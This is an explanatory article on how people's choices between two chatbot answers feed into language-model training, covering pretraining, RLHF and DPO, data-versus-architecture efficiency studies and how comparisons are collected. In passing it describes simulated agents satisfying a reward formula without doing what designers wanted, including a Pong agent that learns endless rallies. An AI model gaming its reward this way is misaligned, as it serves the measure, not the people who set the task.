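# How people's choices between two AI answers are used to train language models

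## How a language model is trained and where human choices enter

Someone with no technical training asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help word a letter to a landlord. ChatGPT shows two answers with this message: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." (A user quoted the message in a forum thread titled *Stupid Feature*.) The person reads both answers and clicks the clearer one.

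When a person clicks to choose between two answers, the question, both answers and the choice are recorded. Google's *Feedback* policy, which covers a site where people try out its models, lists the same items among the things Google stores when someone votes. Such a record is a preference comparison, and anyone who makes one, paid or unpaid, is a rater. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect many comparisons and use them to adjust the programs so that answers like the chosen ones become more likely.

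Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that votes may be used to train a model or only to compare versions of it, depending on the application. OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that if they give feedback, it may train on the whole conversation, even if they have opted out of training. In at least one known case, user feedback was used in training. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used answers ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, along with further comparisons, to make GPT-4 less prone than its predecessor to inventing facts.

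### Parameters, architecture and pretraining

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, used a fixed set of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. The pick is partly random, so one model can produce two different answers to the same question for a rater to compare.

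A language model calculates the probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model's architecture is the design of this calculation. It determines how the parameters combine with the incoming tokens, but doesn't set the parameters' values. For example, when someone fits a straight line, y = ax + b, to a set of points, choosing a line over a curve is a decision about architecture, a and b are the parameters, and the points are the data.

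Most current language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017, though developers vary its details. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute also released its data and code. The model comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its calculation runs through a stack of layers, and in three out of every four layers each token can draw only on a window of 4,096 tokens, which makes long texts less demanding to process (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

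Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, gives the parameters their values, which start out random. The training program takes a stretch of real text and has the model compute probabilities for the next token. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "right", the error is about 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process on more text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text.

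At this stage, people write the text the model learns from, and developers decide which of it to keep, filter out or repeat. Nobody judges the model's answers. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is awkward to use. Given a quiz question, it may well produce more quiz questions, since quizzes tend to continue that way.

### The later stages

Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training", and its first step is usually supervised fine-tuning. In this step, the model trains on a collection of prompts, each paired with an answer worth imitating. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people write some of these answers and existing models write others. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on this new text. The collection is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. *OLMo-Detect*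 (2026) gives about 939,000 prompts for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, the model responds to a question by answering it.

The next stage of training uses preference comparisons, which mark one of two answers as better instead of giving the model a single answer to copy. Developers use these comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate network, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict raters' choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods make the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that raters chose.

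Reinforcement learning with automatic checks does not require anyone to judge individual answers. It uses a set of problems, each with a test that a program can run. The model writes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes mathematics and coding as the usual subjects, because there a program can compare an answer with a known solution. A program can also check some instructions about form, such as Lambert's example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The landlord letter does not qualify, because the program has no correct letter to compare it with.

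Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, gives a simplified summary of the stages: fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and automatic checks teach judgment. In practice, developers combine and order the stages differently. OpenAI describes a single round of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, which combines several rewards, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models. OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then automatic checks, whereas Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO, and one experimental line of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning. Commercial developers also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons and revising the reward model as they go, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

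A preference stage does not have to contain any human votes. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3 built 125,000 of their pairs by a rule of thumb, taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more came from artificial conversations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open recipe, used someone else's published reward model for its RLHF stage and collected no new judgements. The name "human feedback" therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much fresh human judgement a given model received.

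Post-training mostly takes little computing compared with training the base model. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the final training runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). The base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, including a first round of fine-tuning. The rest of post-training took about 7,100 for the version that answers directly, well under 1% of the base figure. The version that writes out its reasoning first took about 96,600, largely because it had to generate enormous numbers of long attempts during reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A stage that takes little computing can still change behaviour a good deal. Fine-tuning, for example, turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions.

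### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for every outcome, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. For a letter, a formula could subtract points for spelling mistakes and length and add points for polite phrases. Training would then produce letters that are short, polite and correctly spelled but useless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought training on human choices to modern neural networks, gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple formula that approximates the goal, but the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what the designer wanted.

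An alternative is to demonstrate the task and have the machine imitate it, as in supervised fine-tuning, but this requires someone who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use, for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily produce it. Similarly, many people who would struggle to write a good letter can tell which of two letters is better, and Lambert considers this one of the main reasons that comparison data works so well.

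Developers could also ask people to score each answer out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found the same problem when people scored text in early experiments. Their tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons gave almost as much information as scores.

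A choice between two answers records which one the rater preferred, but not how strongly, or whether either was good. The user who started the *Stupid Feature* thread complained that ChatGPT sometimes asked for a favourite when the two answers were practically identical or both wrong. Lambert's reply, in effect, is that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are bad, because the less bad one still shows which way to improve. That seems right, but it depends on the rater being able to tell which answer is less bad. Most people can do this with two letters. When two long proofs reach different conclusions, most people can't tell which is better, so judging answers largely loses its advantage over writing them.

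### From simulated robots to text

Researchers had been training machines on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to Atari video games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. Their system ran three processes at the same time. As a simulated robot moved, reinforcement learning adjusted its behaviour to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to judge. The system kept adjusting the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.

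A robot of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. The reward model made the training practical by scoring the robot's behavior in place of a person, so people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the robot's activity.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system that learned from 700 human choices, without access to the true reward formula, did nearly as well as one trained on that formula. For six of the tasks, the raters were contractors who knew neither the simulation nor the algorithm. They got a description of one or two sentences and typically took three to five seconds per choice. One of the researchers made the choices for the other two tasks for lack of time. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices, the system improved on most of them and matched ordinary training on some, but on Qbert it never got past the first level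 with human raters, possibly because such short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The researchers estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices in under an hour, although no reward formula for backflips existed. DeepMind's announcement of the work (2017) listed the backflip among the things that feedback from a non-expert could teach, but Christiano and colleagues state in the paper that they gave the backflip feedback themselves. Contractors might well have succeeded too, since recognising a backflip takes no expertise, but the evidence that lay raters can teach behaviours this way comes from the other tasks.

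In the same paper, when the researchers collected all the choices at the beginning and none during training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the table-tennis game, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless identical rallies. People's choices about a system's earlier behaviour can be a poor guide once training has changed that behaviour.

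Two years later Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to text. Paid raters picked the best of four continuations from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The team used about 5,000 choices for each of two style tasks, cheerful writing and vivid physical description, and 60,000 for models that summarise. In 2020 OpenAI produced better summaries, described in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. It followed in 2022 with InstructGPT, which combined fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning in the sequence that became standard for chatbots.

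The simulated robots began with random movements and learned their skill during the same training that used people's choices, but GPT-2 could already write before raters saw any of its text. A language model's abilities therefore come largely from an earlier stage of training, and it is an open question how much people's comparisons add to those abilities and how much they only select among them.

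People who describe this practice to the public often make two claims. The first is that people who cannot program can improve a language model by choosing between its answers. The second is that a model's ability comes mostly from its training data and only to a minor degree from its architecture. Raters' choices are data, but the second claim does not establish the first, because those choices can be a small share of the data. Olmo 3 had some 260,000 comparisons and trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so the comparisons could have contributed little even if data account for nearly all of the model's ability. The first claim does not depend on the second either, since raters could make a model more useful even if its architecture mattered a great deal.

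## How much ability comes from training data and how much from architecture

People who say that a language model's ability is "in the data" may mean that the training text determines what the finished model knows and does, that better text lets a model learn more from the same amount of computing, or that better text is the main reason models have improved so much over the past decade. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. If two students learn the same facts from the same textbook but one takes ten times as long, the textbook accounts for what they know but not for the difference in speed.

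### Whether the same text produces the same model

*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023), a short blog post, makes the boldest claim for the importance of training data. After almost a year of training models at OpenAI, Betker had noticed that models trained on the same data behave alike if they have enough parameters and train for long enough. Betker concludes that the dataset alone determines behaviour, and that everything else only affects how efficiently training produces it. On this view, names such as ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets.

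There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Suppose that in the training text the word "right" follows a certain phrase 60% of the time. A model's average error on that word, measured by −log p, is lowest when the model gives "right" a probability of exactly 0.6, whatever its architecture. Training therefore pushes every design towards the same probabilities. Some error remains even then, because nobody can fully predict text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to three designs trained on C4, a public collection of web pages, and the error of each seemed to be heading for the same floor of about 1.9. But the models were tiny, and their errors were still far above that floor.

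Betker's post itself gives little evidence for the claim. It contains no measurements, and both of its examples are image generators. The claim also applies only to models with "enough weights and training time" (weights are parameters). Developers have limited amounts of both, so they may never reach the point at which architecture stops mattering.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) provides a good test by training 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on the same corpus. Some were transformers, which can access any earlier token within their window. The others were "linear" models, which compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory and so process long texts with less computation. On 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the best linear models matched or beat the transformers. These results alone would support Betker's view.

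Allen-Zhu then gave the models a few short statements about people's birth years, mixed in some unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. With only 500 tokens of unrelated text, every linear model did worse than the transformers of its size. The models had trained on the same text and had similar test scores, but they differed in a basic skill that people rely on when they paste in a document. Allen-Zhu describes the linear models as learning this skill more slowly, so Betker could reply that they hadn't trained for long enough. But the larger models had already read a trillion tokens, at roughly $100,000 per training run, so even if the linear models caught up after more training, that would be of little help to a developer choosing a design.

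Changing the architecture did not fix every failure in the same experiments. Given Ann's birth year and the statement that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, no model could reliably complete a sentence about Bob's birth year without writing out intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu recommends changing the data, by adding examples of such reasoning to the pretraining text from an early stage.

Other researchers have kept the architecture fixed and changed the text. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, gave teams fixed training code and a large pool of web text, and they competed only on which text to use. Its organisers claimed that their own selection reached a given level of performance with a tenth of the computing, according to Gundlach and colleagues, who add that most older web corpora in the study were within a factor of three of one another. This supports Betker's claim that changing the data changes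 the model, but it can't support the further claim that architecture makes no difference, because the architecture stayed the same.

### Measuring how efficiently a model learns

Researchers compare ways of training by how much computing each one needs to reach the same result. They count computing in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. They usually estimate a training run's total as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 300 million parameters trained on 5.5 billion tokens uses about 10^19 FLOPs.

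Suppose an old method needs 10^19 FLOPs to score 60% on a test, and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^18. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function, f(C), because it can change with the amount of compute, C. The old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C). A method that is twice as efficient in a small experiment may be a hundred times as efficient in a large one, or may lose its advantage altogether.

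Single architectural changes often bring modest gains. Allen-Zhu added small connections that let each token draw directly on the three tokens before it, increasing the number of parameters by less than 0.2%. An 8-billion-parameter transformer with these connections matched the ordinary version's best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after training on about 30% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4.

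Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that ten times the computing multiplies a model's odds of correctly answering a question on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. By the same formula, a compute-equivalent gain of 4 would raise a score of 50% to only about 62%.

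### Recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025

Estimates of progress in these units can look implausibly large. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, guesses that the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which are not that different.

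One explanation is that most of the improvement came from better text. Ho credits Beren Millidge with the best case for this view. Millidge argues that developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, which they probably wouldn't do if it made no difference. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 also trained on more text, however, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better text from the effect of more text. As a cleaner test, Millidge suggested training old and new architectures on both old and new text, using the same amount of computing.

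Patel and Han published such a test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public corpus, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. Besides the architecture, a recipe includes things such as the rule for adjusting the parameters and the schedule for the size of the adjustments. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, came from crawls of the whole web and had gone through much more elaborate filtering.

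Patel and Han compared models trained on different corpora using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Prediction error on a fixed text would have favoured whichever model had trained on similar text. At each computing budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance of parameters and tokens for each combination of corpus and recipe. They then plotted test scores against computing to find how much a newer corpus or recipe needed to match the older one's score.

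At 10^19 FLOPs, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 corpus gave a 12.0-fold compute gain, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two changes affected test scores mostly independently. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the variation in scores, so a better corpus helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one. The compute gains do not simply multiply, however. Their product is 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

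How the corpora rank depends heavily on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus that mixes 22 sources including medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older and simpler OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that much of the Pile has little bearing on multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A test of programming would probably have ranked the corpora differently. Millidge argues that, more generally, developers increasingly choose text to suit the abilities that tests measure. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore reflect a better match between text and test. This has some value, since people care about some abilities more than others, but it is narrower than a general improvement in learning.

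Patel and Han also acknowledge that Olmo 3's larger version used roughly 100,000 times as much computing as their biggest runs. They think better text might matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre material, than for small models with little capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model may have to be trained on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger corpus of lower average quality. They also suspect that their experiment undervalues recipes, because many recipe improvements didn't make small runs more efficient but stopped large ones from breaking down or becoming impossibly slow, problems that hardly arise at 10^19 FLOPs.

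Some evidence suggests that the choice of training text also matters in larger models. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on 25 corpora. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo 3, reports that ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two would be better for the billion-parameter models about 80% of the time. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how large the advantage will be. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, in which a newer corpus beat DataComp-LM's by 3 points and another popular corpus by 7, on an average of ten tests. Allen-Zhu's own change to the architecture added 0.8 points at that size, on a different average. Those runs used nearly 5,000 times as much computing as Patel and Han's largest, and changing the text still made more difference than this change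 to the architecture.

### The change from LSTMs to transformers

A comparison that starts in 2019 leaves out the switch to the transformer, the largest change of architecture in the field's recent history. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, the switch to transformers contributed far more than any other source.

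They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on the records of hundreds of models, that training had become 22,000 times more efficient over those years. When they tested individual innovations on a model of 3.6 million parameters, the gains were far too small to explain this. The improvements also overlapped. Four changes to the transformer should together have given about a 3.5-fold gain if their separate effects multiplied, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

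The LSTM's disadvantage, by contrast, grew with computing. In the fitted curves, the part of the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for a modern transformer, where C is the amount of computing. Ten times the computing therefore removes about 14% of that error for the LSTM and about 19% for the transformer, and the difference compounds with every further tenfold increase. Epoch AI gives figures from the paper's first version, in which the transformer's compute-equivalent gain rose from 6.3 at 10^15 FLOPs to 26 at 3 × 10^16.

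Extending the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the size of a large training run in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. A better balance between model size and amount of text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations contribute 2.6. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the total gain can be calculated from its logarithm.

| Change | Gain | log10 of gain | Share |
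|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two changes account for 3.12 of the 3.53 orders of magnitude gained, or 88%. The total gain is 3,360-fold (the individual gains multiply to 3,386 because they are rounded), and the earlier estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues list better data selection and errors in their own extrapolation as possible sources of the difference.

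It is odd to count a better balance between model size and text as evidence against the importance of data. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that put most additional computing into more parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that they should use smaller models and much more text. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under the old rule, and one of about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens under the new rule. The improvement in method consisted of training on more than eight times as much text.

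The figure of 352 is less certain than the decimal places in the curves suggest, though the evidence that the transformer has a large and growing advantage is much stronger than the evidence for any exact number. The models used to estimate the figure had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho describes the approach as "heroically extrapolating" across five powers of ten. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves anchored at 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The paper's first version put the total at 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

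### How both results can hold

Patel and Han attribute most of the gain to data, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of it to a change of architecture, but they measured different things. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2's, was already a transformer, so their result excludes the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Without that gain, Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold improvement shrinks to about 9.5-fold. Patel and Han also chose the best model size for every recipe, so their result excludes gains from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Removing those gains too leaves a factor of 2.6, close to the 3.7 that Patel and Han found for recipes. The match is partly luck, because the two studies cover different innovations and years, but both results suggest that other changes to the recipe have made transformers only a few times more efficient.

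Gundlach and colleagues' total includes no counterpart to the large gain from data in Patel and Han's experiment, because they trained every model on C4. They also measured prediction error, while the benefits of better text may show up mainly in performance on tasks. Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a forum comment that it doesn't claim data must fill the remaining gap. Fogelson added that the paper's gains are in prediction error, not task performance, and that nobody yet knows how to convert reliably between the two.

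The results also depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 350-fold only at the computing budgets of 2023. In the smallest experiments it was closer to 6- or 8-fold, less than Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes many past improvements to language models as helping more when there is more computing.

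Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains how a single change of architecture can look like steady yearly progress in methods. Suppose everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing until 2025 except the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold with scale, a statistician comparing the two would report a tenfold improvement in methods over those seven years, although nobody had improved the methods since the switch.

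More recently, a small open project called nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. Byrnes splits this roughly 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better text. Byrnes admits having no experience of training language models, and the split is a guess, though its factors multiply to the right total. It is at least consistent with Patel and Han's finding that, once everyone had the transformer, better text contributed more than any other change to the method.

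Ho doubts that either better data or growth in scale explains all of the progress. Some estimates that try to leave out models trained on other models' output still find very fast progress, which is hard to explain mostly by better data. But models also kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and Ho thinks better data explains that year more easily than scale does. Ho considers both factors important.

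### Computing as a third factor

Developers now use far more computing, the most obvious change and one that people can overlook when they argue about data and architecture. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide differences in MMLU-Pro scores among computing, techniques that spread through the field, advantages of particular companies, and a remainder specific to each model.

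For the best models, computing accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the computing used in training grew about 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30% to 85%. The regression predicts a larger rise from computing alone. Shared techniques and company advantages should have raised the score further, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its computing and OpenAI's record would suggest. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or how long it was trained, so the figure for its computing is an outsider's estimate. Computing remained the main driver of performance among the best models when the analysis was repeated without such estimates.

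The pattern is different below the top models. Across all 809 models, computing explained only about a third of the differences in scores. A company could train two models, one of which used its computing more than 40 times as efficiently as the other. The analysis leaves out models that write out their reasoning before answering, which owe much of their strength to later training.

This result doesn't really conflict with the claims about data, because the formula for computing, 6 × parameters × tokens, includes the amount of text. Doubling the text doubles the computing. If a developer adds a trillion tokens of ordinary web pages, the gain is counted under "computing", but if a developer replaces bad pages with good ones, it is counted under "company advantage" or in the part left over. So when a model is trained on far more text than its predecessor, its improvement can be attributed to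 both data and computing. Patel and Han avoided this overlap by holding computing fixed, so their 12-fold gain leaves out the benefit of using more computing to train on more text.

The supply of text may also change which factor matters most. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues observe that computing grows much faster than the amount of text on the web, and ask how to train when text is limited and computing isn't. Simply using more parameters and going through the text more often made models overfit, meaning they fitted their training text too closely and predicted new text worse. Weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing large, prevented this, but its best value was 30 times the usual one. How much a model learned from the same text therefore depended on how it was trained.

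These studies support a weaker version of the slogan. The training text largely determines what a model has the chance to learn, and since 2019 better text has probably improved efficiency more than better recipes have, at least in small models. But the transformer allowed developers to benefit from so much text and computing, and some abilities, such as finding a fact in a document, still depend on the architecture.

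### From pretraining text to people's choices

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining text, which developers measure in trillions of tokens. Preference datasets contain anywhere from a few thousand to millions of comparisons. If each answer has 500 tokens, Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs contain about 260 million tokens, or one for every 23,000 tokens of its pretraining text. Even ten million pairs of that length would equal less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens.

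A rater contributes even less, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes or no. If people had judged all 260,000 pairs, their choices would fit in a file of about 33 kilobytes, smaller than most phone photos.

Patel and Han replaced a model's entire corpus, so their result can't be used to predict what happens when developers train a finished base model on a few hundred thousand choices between answers. Their tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, would also miss much of what raters notice, such as whether a letter to a landlord is polite and clear. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any later training to see what pretraining alone had established.

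Ordinary people's votes did influence pretraining in one case. Reddit users' upvotes helped decide which pages went into OpenWebText, and OpenAI chose GPT-2's training text in much the same way. But those users were choosing among pages that people had written, and a single upvoted link could add thousands of words for a model to learn from, while a vote between two chatbot answers adds no new page.

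A small amount of data can still have a large effect if it comes last in training and concerns exactly the behaviour developers want to change. To find out whether people's choices have such an effect, researchers need to compare the same base model trained with and without them.

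## How comparisons are collected from users, volunteers and paid raters

A preference comparison needs a prompt, two answers and someone to choose between them. Chatbot users write prompts as part of their normal use and occasionally get two answers back. On public comparison websites, or arenas, visitors type a question to see how two unnamed models answer it. Companies also pay contractors, some of whom write their own prompts while others judge answers to other people's prompts.

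### From a prompt to a stored record

The comparisons a model learns from cover only what people have asked. According to Lambert, prompts are now one of the main things developers buy from people, because the mix of prompts determines the mix of topics in later training.

The person who wrote the prompt often judges the answers too. They know best what they meant, but may also have a stake in the result. For example, a tenant who asks whether their landlord is breaking the law may prefer the answer that takes the tenant's side. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether somebody else should judge. Using a separate judge is hardly practical in a long conversation, because the writer would have to wait for the judge's choice before sending the next message.

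The two answers may come from one model run twice, from two versions of it, or from models made by different companies. In a longer conversation, the rater may judge only the last answer or choose after every message. If the rater chooses after every message, the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer, and each choice gives a separate comparison, with the whole conversation up to that point as the prompt.

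An early interface from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, showed two candidate answers at the bottom of the conversation, with space for notes and an overall rating. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because there is little research on how small changes on the screen affect what people choose. Speed can also matter, since users may think a model that reasons before answering is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

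The software then stores the choice with the text it refers to. Companies and researchers use different formats. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, converted several public datasets to a single one, with fields for the conversation, the model's name, an anonymous number for the user, the time, the source, and any details about the user or their feedback. An invented comparison with similar fields might look like this:

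| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 19:42 |
| Source | Side-by-side question in a chat app |
| Rater | Anonymous number 7730, Ireland |
| Language | English |
| Prompt | My heating has been broken for nine days. Write a polite message asking my landlord to fix it this week. |
| Answer A | Hello, the heating in my flat stopped working nine days ago. Could you please arrange a repair this week? I'm happy to fit in with whatever time suits you. Thank you. |
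| Answer B | I am writing to notify you formally of a serious failure in the heating system of the above property, which has now persisted for nine days. Please be advised that I expect you to resolve this matter before the end of the week and that I reserve the right to take further action. |
| Models | Version 12 for both answers |
| Choice | A |
| Strength | Much better |
| Comment | None |

Training mostly uses the prompt, the two answers and the choice. The other fields help developers sort the records, for example to check whether a model does worse in some languages. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. One rater might pick A because it is friendlier and another because it is shorter, and their records would look the same. Telling these reasons apart takes many comparisons, including some between long, friendly answers and short, curt ones.

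### Forced choices, ties and degrees of preference

On the simplest scale, the rater must pick one of the two answers. This keeps the data simple, but it records a preference even when the rater has none. Suppose that in 40 out of 100 pairs the answers are practically identical. Raters will split those 40 votes roughly 20 to 20, and the data won't distinguish them from the 60 votes that reflect a real preference. Lambert got two nearly identical answers from ChatGPT and uses them as an example of how noisy such data can be. A "tie" button lets developers set these pairs aside, but it also lets tired raters avoid difficult choices.

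On other scales, raters mark how much better the preferred answer is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic used eight points in its early work. An even number leaves no midpoint, so raters have to favour one answer. To train its reward model, Anthropic kept only which answer was preferred, so strong and slight preferences counted the same.

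Some projects have raters score each answer separately, say from one to five, and then turn the scores into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen answer that scored lower. Thumbs up and thumbs down are a two-point version of this scoring. Each rating applies to a single answer, so developers can't use it directly as a comparison. Researchers have proposed methods for training on single ratings, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization, but Lambert notes that these are less explored.

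### Why developers want answers from their own model

Developers prefer comparisons between answers written by the model they are training or a close relative of it. They call these comparisons on-policy data, because "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the system that acts. In the invented record, both answers come from version 12, so the comparison is on-policy for a company now training version 13.

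Comparisons between other models' answers can miss the mistakes a model makes. A model that never misspells a word gains little from a choice between a misspelled letter and a correct one. But if it has started opening every letter with a long apology, raters need to see letters that open that way. Training also creates new habits, so old comparisons gradually become less useful. Christiano and colleagues found the same problem with simulated robots when people gave all their feedback at the start.

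The evidence that language models benefit from on-policy data, meaning comparisons of answers from the model being trained, is weaker than developers' confidence might suggest. Lambert cites *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025) as finding that on-policy data works better in RLHF than popular datasets that pool answers from many models, but also says that the need for it "is not well documented". Some of the evidence is indirect. For example, Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 rounds, which would make little sense if a single early collection had worked as well.

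Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because a base model can learn to imitate example answers no matter who wrote them. A developer can therefore buy example answers well in advance, but has to collect comparisons while the model is being trained.

### Choices and thumbs in chatbots

Chatbot companies get on-policy comparisons, in which the answers come from their own current models, almost for free. The prompts are also real requests from users. Lambert likens the side-by-side questions in ChatGPT to the tests other technology companies run by showing a new feature to a small share of their users.

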